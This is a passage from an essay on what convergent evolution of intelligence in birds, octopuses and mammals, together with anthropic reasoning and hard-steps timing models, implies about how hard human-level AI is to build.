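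The team next sequenced RNA, which shows which genes a cell is using, from 3,123 early-born neurons in chicks and 3,634 in mice. Excitatory neurons pass signals on, and inhibitory neurons dampen them. The researchers pooled the cells from both species and grouped them by gene use. In four of the six excitatory groups, more than 85% of the cells came from a single species. None of the four inhibitory groups was as dominated by one species. The inhibitory neurons therefore look inherited from a common ancestor, while most of the excitatory neurons, which form the circuit's three stages, do not.

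Comparing birth dates can reveal a conserved circuit even after 300 million years of separate evolution. The same laboratory had used the method on the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, and found that its neurons appear in much the same order across several of these species.

In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2024, first released as a preprint), Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues studied the whole chicken pallium. They sequenced 91,829 cells from adults and 142,429 from embryos at eight stages, the last a day or two before hatching, and compared them with cells from lizards, turtles and mice. Nearly every type of inhibitory neuron in the chicken had a clear counterpart in the mouse, as did excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Most excitatory neurons elsewhere in the pallium had diverged.

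Zaremba and colleagues also compared two parts of the chicken brain, the hyperpallium and the nidopallium, which makes up most of the DVR. The two come from different embryonic regions, and their neurons mostly differ until shortly before hatching. In adults, several of their cell types are almost indistinguishable. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the surge in sensory input after hatching completes the change. Whatever the cause, neurons with separate origins can end up using nearly the same genes, so a resemblance between adult cells is weaker evidence of common ancestry than Karten's side needed.

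Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, studied enhancers, stretches of DNA that switch genes on in particular cells. They trained separate deep-learning models on human, mouse and chicken data to predict a cell's type from its active DNA, then tested each model on the other species. The mammalian models correctly identified the chicken's inhibitory neurons and its non-neuronal cells, such as those that support and insulate neurons. The models matched excitatory neurons only loosely, and one chicken type resembled several mammalian types.

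The team also put a chicken enhancer, attached to a gene for a fluorescent protein, into the brains of living mice. The protein appeared mainly in the striatum, as the models had predicted. This is good evidence that some genetic switches still work after 320 million years of separation. But the striatum lies below the pallium, and nobody disputes that birds and mammals inherited it from a common ancestor, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they inherited the circuits Karten had compared.

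All three teams found one partial match in gene expression among the excitatory neurons, between the chick's mesopallium and the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. But the wiring differs. The mesopallium mostly connects with other parts of the forebrain, whereas many of the mouse neurons it resembles send signals to the thalamus. The teams disagreed about intermediate progenitors, cells that multiply the number of neurons in a growing mammalian brain. Zaremba and colleagues found a clear counterpart in chickens, but Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found at most a small population with a different genetic profile.

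### What the studies leave open

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out homology. The common ancestor may have had the circuit, and its descendants may have kept it while changing how it develops. They think separate origins are more likely, partly because nobody has confirmed such a circuit in fish or described one in amphibians. They also know of no brain circuit accepted as homologous that develops so differently between species. Their argument assumes that a conserved circuit must keep developing the same way, and biologists who define homology by the adult cells can reject that assumption.

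Experts drew different conclusions from the same results. Maria Tosches, who studies brain evolution at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right. Onur Güntürkün, a neuroscientist at Ruhr University Bochum who once worked with Karten, thought the findings were closer to Karten's ideas. Fernando García-Moreno, who helped lead two of the studies, said both men were right.

Marco Grillo, another member of the Rueda-Alaña team, compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). The comparison also shows why both sides can claim support, because birds and bats evolved wings separately but from a forelimb that their common ancestor already had.

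None of the three teams studied a crow, a parrot or an ape. Chickens, mice and geckos all have the three-stage circuit, so it can't be what makes a crow cleverer than a chicken. The basic circuit evolved once on Karten's view and at least twice on Puelles's. In either case, crows and apes probably evolved their extra abilities later and separately, because most of their relatives lack them.

### Counting neurons instead of weighing brains

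Güntürkün told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain. Part of the explanation is that brain weight is a poor guide to neuron count. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist, helped develop a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in samples. A team led by Seweryn Olkowicz and Pavel Němec in Prague used the method on birds in 2016.

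| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee (estimate) | about 400 g | 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | about 20 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | about 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Common octopus | a few grams | about 500 million, counting the whole nervous system | has no pallium |
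| Honeybee | about 1 mg | about 1 million | has no pallium |

A raven's brain averages roughly 160 million neurons per gram, compared with 70 million for a chimpanzee's and 57 million for a human's. Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium. Ravens have more than half of their neurons there, while humans have less than a fifth there and most in the cerebellum. A macaw has slightly more pallial neurons than a rhesus monkey, whose brain is about four times as heavy.

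Packing density matters because neurons and their connections do the computing, and a heavy brain may just have large, widely spaced cells. Closely packed neurons also need shorter connections, so signals between them take less time and energy. But density is useful only if there are also enough neurons. Honeybees have the most densely packed neurons in the table, but only about a million of them.

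Neuron counts partly explain the ability of birds. A chimpanzee has about five times as many pallial neurons as a raven, yet ravens matched apes on most of the tests in the previous section. Rhesus monkeys also have more than ravens, about 1.7 billion, but monkeys have failed planning tasks like those ravens pass. One count found about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, which is more than twice the human figure. If that is right, the number of cortical neurons can't be the only thing that separates humans from other animals.

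### Four features of clever birds and mammals

Güntürkün and colleagues looked for other features that clever birds and mammals share, and they propose four that complex cognition may require. One of these is a large number of associative neurons in the pallium, meaning neurons that combine information instead of handling a single sense or movement. Another is an area with the same function as the mammalian prefrontal cortex, which helps to hold a goal in mind and choose between actions. In birds this area is the nidopallium caudolaterale, which is at the back of the forebrain, whereas the prefrontal cortex is at the front.

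The associative areas of both groups also receive a dense supply of dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain learn from rewards. The remaining feature is flexible working memory, in which patterns of neural activity hold information for a few seconds after the stimulus has gone. Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that the four features evolved separately in birds and mammals and may be hard to replace.

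These features may well be useful, but comparing two vertebrate groups can't show that intelligence needs them. The groups' common ancestor already had neurons that release dopamine, so both lineages were likely to use them. Pigeons also have a nidopallium caudolaterale with a rich dopamine supply, but they aren't considered as intelligent as crows. To find out which features intelligence requires, researchers need to study an intelligent invertebrate.

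### The octopus

Shigeno, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Cephalopod Brains*, review what is known about the octopus, the best candidate for a separately evolved intelligence. Its brain has more than 30 distinct lobes and surrounds the oesophagus. The brain forms as several ganglia, clusters of neurons also found in other molluscs, fuse in the growing embryo. About two-thirds of an octopus's neurons are in its arms.

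The vertical lobe, at the top of the brain, is important for learning and memory. It has over 25 million neurons, more than half of all the neurons in the part of the brain above the oesophagus. Together with a neighbouring lobe, it forms the largest known learning and memory centre in any invertebrate. Anatomists have compared its function to that of memory regions in the mammalian forebrain, without implying that the two share an origin.

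Other parts of the octopus brain are less like those of mammals. The motor areas of mammals contain maps of the body, in which neighbouring patches control neighbouring body parts. When researchers stimulated the higher motor centres of the octopus with electrodes, they found no such map. Shigeno and colleagues report some signs of one in lower centres, particularly those that control skin colour.

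Cephalopod and vertebrate brains have more in common at the level of genes. Squid and vertebrate embryos both use a gene called *Pax-6* in the developing eyes and the front of the brain. In cuttlefish embryos, a set of related genes divides the nervous system into zones in an order that resembles the vertebrate spinal cord. This is deep homology, as with eyes, because the common ancestor probably already used these genes to lay out a simple nervous system. The octopus genome also has many new features, including genes that are found only in octopuses and are active in the brain. Octopuses also edit the RNA copies of their genes extensively, especially in nerve cells, which lets one gene produce several versions of a protein.

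Biologists have to consider inheritance even for the octopus. Higher brain centres are missing from the more primitive species in each invertebrate group. The usual interpretation is that the centres evolved separately in each group, but Shigeno and colleagues also describe the alternative, that a distant ancestor had such centres and the simpler species lost them. They count more than five separate origins of a centralised nervous system. Even if they are wrong about some of these, the ancestor that octopuses share with us had only a very simple nervous system.

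### Enough neurons, or the right inheritance?

This evidence may mean that many kinds of brain can support intelligence if they have enough neurons. The variety of brain layouts supports this reading. Birds are intelligent without cortical layers, and *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* discusses them alongside the reeler mouse, a mutant whose cortical neurons don't form their normal layers but still perform many of their usual functions. Octopuses have neither a cortex nor a DVR.

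But birds and mammals share the three-stage circuit, and if they evolved it separately, something favoured that arrangement. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues looked for a reason by simulating networks that gained neurons in the order observed in mice or chicks. The two versions developed similar spontaneous activity, and a measure of network structure was generally higher with the real order than with a shuffled one. Since the model connects its neurons at random, this is only a hint that both lineages faced the same constraints. According to *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, the circuits also differ in that the combining neurons in birds send more feedback to the rest of the circuit, and some of the receiving neurons connect directly to the striatum, which helps to select movements.

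The competing interpretation is that the difficult steps toward intelligence had already evolved in the shared ancestor of birds and mammals. Both groups inherited their inhibitory neurons, many of their genetic switches and the stem cells that produce the pallium. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues note that similar inhibitory neurons exist in turtles, lizards, amphibians and even lampreys, jawless fish whose lineage split from ours long before there were land animals. These neurons are therefore very old and may be necessary for vertebrate intelligence, but many animals have had them without becoming especially clever.

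The octopus lineage separated from ours before the pallium existed, so the only inherited parts common to all the intelligent lineages are neurons that can learn, the chemistry of their connections and some genes for laying out a nervous system. On present evidence, both readings are partly right, because neurons that can learn evolved before these lineages split, and intelligent brains built from them then evolved several times.

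The repeated evolution of intelligence is therefore evidence only about how hard it is to get from learning neurons to flexible intelligence, not about how hard it was to evolve the neurons. This weakens the argument about AI less than it might seem to, because engineers already have artificial units that learn. The argument would fail if real neurons have some important ability, inherited by every clever animal, that the artificial ones lack.

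### Would a crow's brain scale up?

Even if several brain designs can produce an animal as clever as a crow, some of them might not produce a more intelligent one, however many neurons evolution added. If most of the separate origins had this limit, convergence would make human-level intelligence seem easier to reach than it is.

Physical limits on nerve signalling make this worry worth taking seriously. Octopuses lack myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals in vertebrate nerves. Without it, signal speed rises only with the square root of a nerve fibre's diameter, so doubling the speed requires a fibre four times as wide, with sixteen times the cross-section. A much larger octopus brain would therefore have either slow communication or thick fibres that take up a lot of its space.

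Rodent species with larger brains have larger neurons, so each extra gram of brain adds fewer of them. Herculano-Houzel calculated that a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, would weigh about 35 kilograms. Neurons stay about the same size across primate species, so doubling the weight of the brain roughly doubles the number of neurons. By her estimate, a typical primate with a brain as heavy as ours would have about 93 billion neurons, close to the human number.

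In the number and density of its neurons, the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain. It has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, packed about as densely as expected for a primate brain of its size. This is evidence against the idea that the step from ape to human needed a wholly new kind of brain. But neuron counts don't measure changes in how neurons connect, and some of our advantage may come from small changes in wiring that were hard to evolve. Humans also gained language and a long childhood in which to learn from others.

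The primate evidence shows only that the primate design can scale. Nobody knows whether a crow's brain could grow to a hundred times its present size and keep improving, since extra weight makes flight harder and no bird has ever had a brain that large. If only the primate design scales, human-level intelligence depended on a lineage happening to have the right kind of neurons before it grew a large brain, and we can learn little from crows and octopuses about how often that happens.

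## How observer selection limits what our own evolution can prove

The evolutionary case for AI rests partly on clever birds and octopuses and partly on our own evolution. Our own evolution is a biased sample, because only a species that evolved intelligence can ask about its evolution. Shulman and Bostrom worked out how much this bias weakens the case.

### The argument, premise by premise

Shulman and Bostrom divide the argument into smaller steps than Chalmers did:

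1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution to produce.
3. If human intelligence is non-hard for evolution, then human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If human-level AI is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably build it before too long.
5. So engineers will probably build it before too long.

They accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. The third needs support from outside evolution, such as a record of engineers solving hard problems. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman cites fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are hard for evolution but fairly easy for a modern civilisation. He therefore treats evolution's difficulty as an upper bound on ours. But if someone is already confident that engineers can solve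 even problems that are extremely hard for evolution, they don't need the evolutionary argument.

Selection effects threaten the second premise. Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Page (2007) estimates in *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* that the observable universe probably has no more than 10^24 planets. Yet in both scenarios, every civilisation finds that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet.

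Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. We could exist without bats, so if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it. Finding sonar on Earth is therefore good evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. Our own intelligence doesn't provide the same evidence, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without intelligence.

The problem also affects forecasts that use the evolution anchor. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* points out that evolution may have run on many planets and produced general intelligence on very few. If it did so on one planet in a million, for example, we would expect to repeat Earth's whole evolutionary computation about a million times before getting general intelligence.

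### Two rules for learning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what we can learn from the fact that we exist. The two leading rules are the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) and the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA). Under SSA, one should reason as if drawn at random from all actual observers in a chosen reference class. Under SIA, one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. People who accept SIA usually combine it with SSA, and "SIA" below means the combination.

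Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, each alone in a numbered room, and on tails he creates 1,000. You know this set-up, and then learn that your room is numbered between 1 and 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under SSA, heads and tails are equally likely until you learn your room number. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, so the chance of finding yourself there is 1. If it landed tails, only 10 people in 1,000 are there, so the chance is 0.01. The odds are therefore 100 to 1 in favour of heads, a probability of 100/101, or about 99%.

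Under SIA, the odds start at 100 to 1 for tails, because tails creates 100 times as many people who could be you. Learning your room number then favours heads by the same factor, so you finish at even odds.

The same reasoning applies to planets. Suppose the reference class for SSA is all evolved intelligent beings. Every one of them finds that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, whether this is common or happens on only one in 10^1000 planets. Our existence is equally likely in both scenarios, so it doesn't change the odds of either.

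By contrast, the easy scenario has about 10^1000 times as many observers like us, so SIA multiplies its odds by the same factor. No ordinary evidence could outweigh this. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the other evidence made the hard scenario a trillion trillion times more probable, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is easier to evolve than it is in that scenario.

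The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses under which more observers see what we see. We live on a planet that took 4.5 billion years to produce us, and we see no aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly almost everywhere, few civilisations would arise as late as ours, and an older one might have colonised Earth before we appeared. SIA therefore doesn't imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, and is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

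### Why SIA's verdict troubles people

This conclusion gets almost all its strength from the rule rather than from fossils or brains. Many people find that suspicious, and a thought experiment called the Presumptuous Philosopher shows why. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, describes a version with two theories that fit the ordinary evidence equally well, one predicting about ten trillion intelligent species in the universe and the other about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA considers the first theory a trillion times more likely. Almost no experiment could change this philosopher's mind, because the chance that someone botched or faked the experiment is much greater than one in a trillion.

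The problem is worse for infinite universes. If you give any positive probability to a universe containing infinitely many observers like us, SIA raises that probability to 1. In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, Ćirković judged several arguments for SIA to be flawed or inconclusive.

Rejecting SIA also has drawbacks. SSA on its own supports the Doomsday Argument, which starts from the fact that you are roughly the 60 billionth human. That position would be more typical if only a few hundred billion people ever live than if hundreds of trillions do, so SSA raises the probability that humanity will die out fairly soon. SIA cancels this effect. Neal considers the Doomsday Argument absurd because its conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice of reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. That choice reflects no belief about the world, so it shouldn't change what we believe about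 extinction.

### Conditioning on all the evidence instead

Neal proposes dropping both assumptions and conditioning on everything you know, including all your memories. You then ask how probable each theory makes it that someone with exactly those memories exists. Suppose a theory implies C suitable planets, each with a tiny chance ε of producing such a person. The probability that the person exists is then about εC, so a theory with a million times as many suitable planets makes that person's existence about a million times as probable.

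This is usually the same result as SIA gives, so abandoning both assumptions doesn't make our existence neutral evidence again. It still counts heavily against the scenario in which one planet in 10^1000 succeeds. But Neal also shows why the method need not favour ever more crowded galaxies. Let p be the chance that someone with your memories arises if no other species interferes. When p is higher, other intelligent species are also more common, and one of them might colonise Earth first. If fpV is the expected number of species that would interfere, where f and V measure how far and how readily species spread, then

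P(you exist) = p × exp(−fpV)

Your existence is most likely when fpV = 1, which means we should expect about one interfering species. If p were a million times lower, your existence would be about 370,000 times less likely. The lack of visible aliens therefore limits how easily intelligence can evolve, but the method still counts strongly against intelligence being extremely rare.

Supporters of SSA reply that a very large universe contains every possible observation, including misleading ones made by freak observers that form out of random fluctuations. Merely knowing that someone has made an observation would then tell us nothing. *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, a chapter of Bostrom's book on the subject, argues that science needs something like SSA to escape this problem. When resolving these puzzles, Neal avoids the problem by considering only universes too small to be likely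 to contain two people with identical memories. He finds no clear answer when theories disagree about the size of the universe.

It is also unclear whether observers need a special rule. *Antropocentric Bias* describes such a puzzle with coloured balls instead of people. If you have a green ball and don't know which of two groups it came from, it more likely came from the larger one. This suggests that ordinary reasoning about samples explains at least some of the intuitions behind these rules.

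### Clever animals outside our own ancestry

Convergent evolution counts as evidence under all of these approaches, because we would exist whether or not crows and octopuses had become intelligent. Page likewise argues that we can call an evolutionary step probable only if it happened outside our own ancestral line, and suggests looking at what octopuses evolved after their lineage split from ours.

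Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation to show how such evidence works under SSA. If you initially think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us, then after finding it on Earth you should consider the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. The same holds for octopus-level intelligence, provided our existence didn't depend on octopuses.

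Choosing a trait because we are extreme in it is another kind of selection to avoid. *Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver 2007) illustrates this with elephants. If elephants plotted nose length over the past 200 million years, they would see noses lengthen steadily up to the elephant's trunk, and might conclude that evolution favours long noses. People who plot brain size relative to body size make a similar mistake when they include our own lineage. Without it, the chart still shows increases in birds, dolphins, and the group containing carnivores and hoofed mammals, but most lineages stay flat. A fair estimate therefore has to include lineages that had the opportunity to become clever and did not.

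The following example uses made-up numbers to show how strong the evidence could be. Suppose ten lineages outside our ancestry started with simple nervous systems, and three of them became about as clever as crows. If each lineage had the same independent chance p of success, the probability of exactly three successes is

120 × p³ × (1 − p)⁷

This comes to about 0.117 if p is 0.5 (the easy hypothesis) and about 0.00000012 if p is 0.001 (the hard one). The result is about 980,000 times as likely on the easy hypothesis as on the hard one. Someone who started out thinking the hard hypothesis a thousand times more probable should end up thinking the easy one nearly a thousand times more probable.

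The example leaves out our own lineage, whose success we were bound to observe. Counting it as an ordinary success would multiply the ratio by another 500 without adding any evidence.

The ratio also depends heavily on how many of the successes evolved separately. It falls to about 980 with two successes in ten, and to about 1 with one success, which would favour neither hypothesis. If two of the three intelligent lineages had inherited their intelligence from a shared ancestor, the evidence would lose most of its strength.

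The number of lineages we count as candidates also matters. The biologist Ernst Mayr, quoted by Lineweaver, counted more than 28 major groups of animals and thought intelligence had evolved only in the one containing vertebrates and, doubtfully, in cephalopods. If a thousand lineages had a real opportunity to evolve intelligence and three did, the best estimate of p would be 0.003, which is far below the easy hypothesis's 0.5 but still vastly greater than one in 10^1000. Convergence therefore supports the claim that crow-level intelligence is not fantastically rare much more strongly than the claim that it evolves easily.

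### Luck that all the lineages shared

In the example, p is the chance of success for a lineage that already has Earth's environment and a particular ancestor. Suppose only one planet in a million evolves nervous systems that can grow into clever brains, but half the lineages on such a planet then become clever. Observers would arise only on those planets, where they would see several clever lineages and might conclude that intelligence is easy to evolve.

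Shulman lists three ways to interpret animal intelligence. One is that the common ancestor had an unusually extensible brain design, which we see because observers evolve only where it exists. The others are that human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, or that there is a hard step between animals such as crows and humans.

Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, so they take the possibility of a lucky ancestor seriously. The ancestor might also have had some obscure genetic or physiological mechanism that made later intelligence possible but had no visible effect at the time. However, they point out that computer models of individual neurons predict the behaviour of real ones very well, which makes it less likely that neurons have a hidden property engineers can't reproduce.

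Lineweaver takes the idea of shared luck further. The lineages that evolved eyes had been separate for only about 500 million of the 4 billion years of life's history. Before that they shared the same ancestors, so they later built their eyes "in the same workshop, with the same tools". Lineweaver thinks this shared history, rather than a universal pressure towards intelligence, explains why both dolphins and humans evolved big brains.

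This is a strong objection to predicting intelligent aliens, who would share none of that history, but a weaker one to predicting AI. Much of the shared history produced molecular machinery that computers don't need, such as the cell's energy supply.

Earth's environment could also have been unusually favourable. Shulman and Bostrom mention the laws of physics, the layout of the Solar System and the planet's geology, but think such luck is unlikely to pose a serious problem for AI designers. A lucky environment matters more if it selected for intelligence in some unusual way, because engineers would then have to find training tasks that do the same.

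Shared luck also means the lineages may not be independent trials. For example, if the asteroid that ended the age of dinosaurs allowed large brains to evolve in both birds and mammals, crows, elephants and apes all benefited from one accident. Octopuses would be a better check, because conditions in the sea were different.

### From crow to human

The same example provides little evidence about how hard it is to get from a crow's intelligence to ours. Let q be the chance that a lineage at the crow's level goes on to reach human level. Our own success doesn't count, which leaves three lineages that reached the crow's level and went no further. If q is 0.5, the chance that all three would stop there is 0.5³, or one in eight. If q is one in a million, the chance is almost 1. The evidence therefore favours the lower value of q by about eight to one, which is much weaker than the million to one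 for the earlier stage.

Even eight to one may be too high. Shulman and Bostrom note that humans have caused mass extinctions, including those of all other hominids, and now firmly occupy the niche of dominant tool user. If the first technological species usually prevents a second, then a new civilisation will normally be alone, whatever the value of q. The absence of equals would then not be evidence that the step is hard. Pre-empting other species might take the ability to manipulate objects as well as cleverness, since a species without that ability is unlikely to develop technology. Most of the clever lineages have suitable limbs, beaks or trunks, though whales and dolphins may be exceptions.

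According to *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021), whether a trait evolves repeatedly depends on how strongly a niche selects for it and how many organisms with the trait the niche can support. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, list several reasons why an innovation may appear only once without being improbable. The first organisms to have it may outcompete those that develop it later, or change the environment so that it can't evolve again. It may also have evolved several times, with all but one of the lineages disappearing without a trace.

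Photosynthesis in complex cells shows how easily evidence of an independent origin could disappear. About 100 million years ago, an amoeba called *Paulinella* independently turned a captured bacterium into a permanent photosynthetic part. Until biologists recognised this, they had long believed that complex cells had done so only once, more than a billion years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and Mills and colleagues point out that if these species had lived and died out in the distant past, nobody could have recognised them as a separate origin.

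They suggest that human-like intelligence might similarly have evolved several times among our close relatives before humans took over the niche. Neanderthals are the obvious candidate, but researchers still debate whether humans drove them to extinction. Neanderthals also shared a recent ancestor with us and probably inherited much of their intelligence from it. Even if they were as intelligent as us, they would add little evidence about how easily human-like intelligence could evolve from crows or octopuses.

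Shulman and Bostrom say that estimating q properly would require the kind of correction researchers use for disasters that could wipe out humanity. Survivors will find no such disaster in their past, however common these disasters are, so a simple count would underestimate the danger. Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this effect is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. If Thomas's reasoning also applied to rival species, our lack of equals would be stronger evidence that the final step is hard.

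Pre-emption also can't explain why no other species developed technology before we did. Lineweaver notes that dolphins and their relatives had evolved large brains by about 20 million years ago but never built a radio telescope, the usual test of technological intelligence in the search for aliens. If large-brained lineages have a constant chance of developing technology each year, and the average wait is 5 million years, dolphins had only about a 2% chance of going 20 million years without it. If the average wait is 200 million years, the chance was about 90%. This is some evidence that the step from large brains to technology isn't quick, but dolphins live underwater and have no hands, so they may have been unable to take that step however intelligent they were.

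## What the timing of evolution says about improbable steps

Dates can help us judge how hard an evolutionary step is, as with dolphins' 20 million years without technology. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter applied similar reasoning to the whole history of life. Mills and colleagues explain that he started from the coincidence that humans appeared when the Earth was nearly 5 billion years old, while the Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years in all. Biology determines the first number and nuclear physics the second, so there is no obvious reason for them to be within about a factor of two of each other.

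Carter considered how long evolution would need, on average, to produce observers like us. If it needed far less time than the Sun provides, we should find ourselves on a much younger planet. If it needed about as long as the Sun lasts, the coincidence would remain unexplained. If it needs far longer, most planets never produce observers, and on the lucky few that do, observers usually appear late in the time available, as we did. Carter chose this last explanation, which implies that our ancestors passed at least one hard step, a transition needed for human-like intelligence whose expected waiting time exceeds the habitable life of the planet.

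### Picking locks against the clock

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson used locks to show how hard steps behave. In his example, you have one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The first has one dial with ten numbers, the second has two dials, and so on.

| Lock | Average time with no deadline | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
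| 1 | 0.01 hours | 0.0096 hours |
| 2 | 0.1 hours | 0.075 hours |
| 3 | 1 hour | 0.20 hours |
| 4 | 10 hours | 0.24 hours |
| 5 | 100 hours | 0.24 hours |

About one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and the successful ones finish with an average of 0.24 hours left. The fifth lock is ten times as hard as the fourth but takes no longer in a successful attempt, because anyone who spent hours on either would have run out of time. So once we know a step was hard, we can learn almost nothing about how hard it was from the time it took on Earth.

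The general formula follows from the same idea. If a step happens at a low constant rate λ, the chance that it happens within time t is about λt. For n hard steps that must happen in a fixed order, the chance of completing them all within t is about

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

The n! appears because only one of the n! possible orders of the steps counts. To find the chance that a successful planet finishes by time t, we divide this expression by its value at T, the length of the habitable window. The rates and the n! cancel, leaving (t/T)ⁿ.

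Suppose the Earth has been habitable for 4.4 billion years and will stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so T is 5.5 billion years. The chance of finishing all n steps as early as we did is then 0.8ⁿ, and the average time left over is T/(n + 1).

| Number of hard steps | Chance that a successful planet finishes within 4.4 billion years | Average time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 billion years |
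| 2 | 64% | 1.8 billion years |
| 4 | 41% | 1.1 billion years |
| 7 | 21% | 0.7 billion years |
| 12 | 7% | 0.4 billion years |

Four steps fit best, but one or seven would not be surprising, and even twelve is possible. The estimate also depends on how long the Earth will stay habitable. In 1983 Carter assumed that life could last as long as the Sun burned hydrogen, and he inferred only one or two hard steps. Later climate models suggested that the brightening Sun will make the Earth too hot in about a billion years. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), Carter therefore raised his estimate to five or six, and considered anything from four to eight reasonable.

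His six candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, complex cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and human civilisation. The model predicts that hard steps will be evenly spaced on average, and the known gaps between these candidates range from 0.6 to 1.3 billion years. This is weaker support than it seems, because the model also predicts a lot of scatter. Hanson calculated a standard deviation of at least 76% of the average gap. For a similar list of five popular candidates, Mills and colleagues found an average gap of 0.84 billion years and a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion. The gaps are more regular than the model predicts, perhaps because some researchers have used even spacing to judge whether a step was hard.

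### Hard steps within animal evolution

Nobody building AI has to repeat the origin of life, so for forecasting it matters when the hard steps happened. Suppose there were seven, and human intelligence completed the last of them just now. Under the model, each of the other six is equally likely to have happened at any time in the preceding 4.4 billion years. The chance that at least one of them happened in the last s billion years is

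1 − (1 − s/4.4)⁶

| Since our lineage split from that of | Time | Chance of another hard step |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 6 million years | 0.8% |
| Elephants | 100 million years | 13% |
| Crows | 320 million years | 36% |
| Octopuses | 560 million years | 56% |

A second hard step since we split from chimpanzees is therefore very unlikely, but there could easily have been one somewhere in animal evolution. The chance of that may be higher than 56%. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) found that if catastrophes harm complex life more than simple life, hard steps tend to cluster near the present, and that the last 500 million years may include some that researchers have overlooked.

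Timing can't settle whether such a step had anything to do with intelligence, so the evidence has to come from convergence. If it were improbable to get from a worm's nervous system to a crow's intelligence, several lineages would have had to make that improbable transition independently. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, a forum post, uses this point to narrow down where what Hanson calls the Great Filter lies. Hanson reasons that because no civilisation has visibly colonised the universe, at least one step between lifeless matter and a spacefaring species must be extremely improbable. One of his candidates is the appearance of tool-using animals with big brains. The post argues that dolphin-level intelligence seems to evolve easily from very low levels, in which case the filter must be either earlier, for example in the origin of complex cells, or later, between dolphins and a technological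 civilisation.

Dates also provide some evidence about that later stage. Suppose that 100 million years ago early placental mammals already had everything a lineage needed to start evolving towards human-level intelligence, and that such animals can survive for another 1.1 billion years. If the remaining step was hard, then on planets where it is completed, it is equally likely to happen at any point in those 1.2 billion years, so the chance of it happening in the first 100 million is one in twelve. An easy step could well have been completed by then, so our early arrival favours an easy step by up to twelve to one.

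We found in the previous section that the clever lineages that never reached human level favour a hard final step by at most eight to one, which roughly cancels the evidence from timing. But neither ratio is very certain. If we count from our common ancestor with octopuses, the chance of reaching human level this early rises to about one in three, and the timing ratio falls to three to one. It falls to two to one if mammals have only another 100 million years.

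### Estimating how hard the steps were

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues instead chose up to four transitions (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence) and used the date of each to estimate how hard it was, measured by its expected waiting time, β.

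Their method corrects for the fact that we could only observe transitions that finished in time. With a single transition that took time t on a planet habitable for time L, the probability density of the observed date is

(1/β) × exp(−t/β) / (1 − exp(−L/β))

If β is much shorter than t, this expression is close to zero, so the fossil record rules out very fast transitions. But as β grows, the expression levels off at 1/L, so an expected wait of a trillion years fits the record as well as a wait of a trillion trillion years. The same is true for several transitions.

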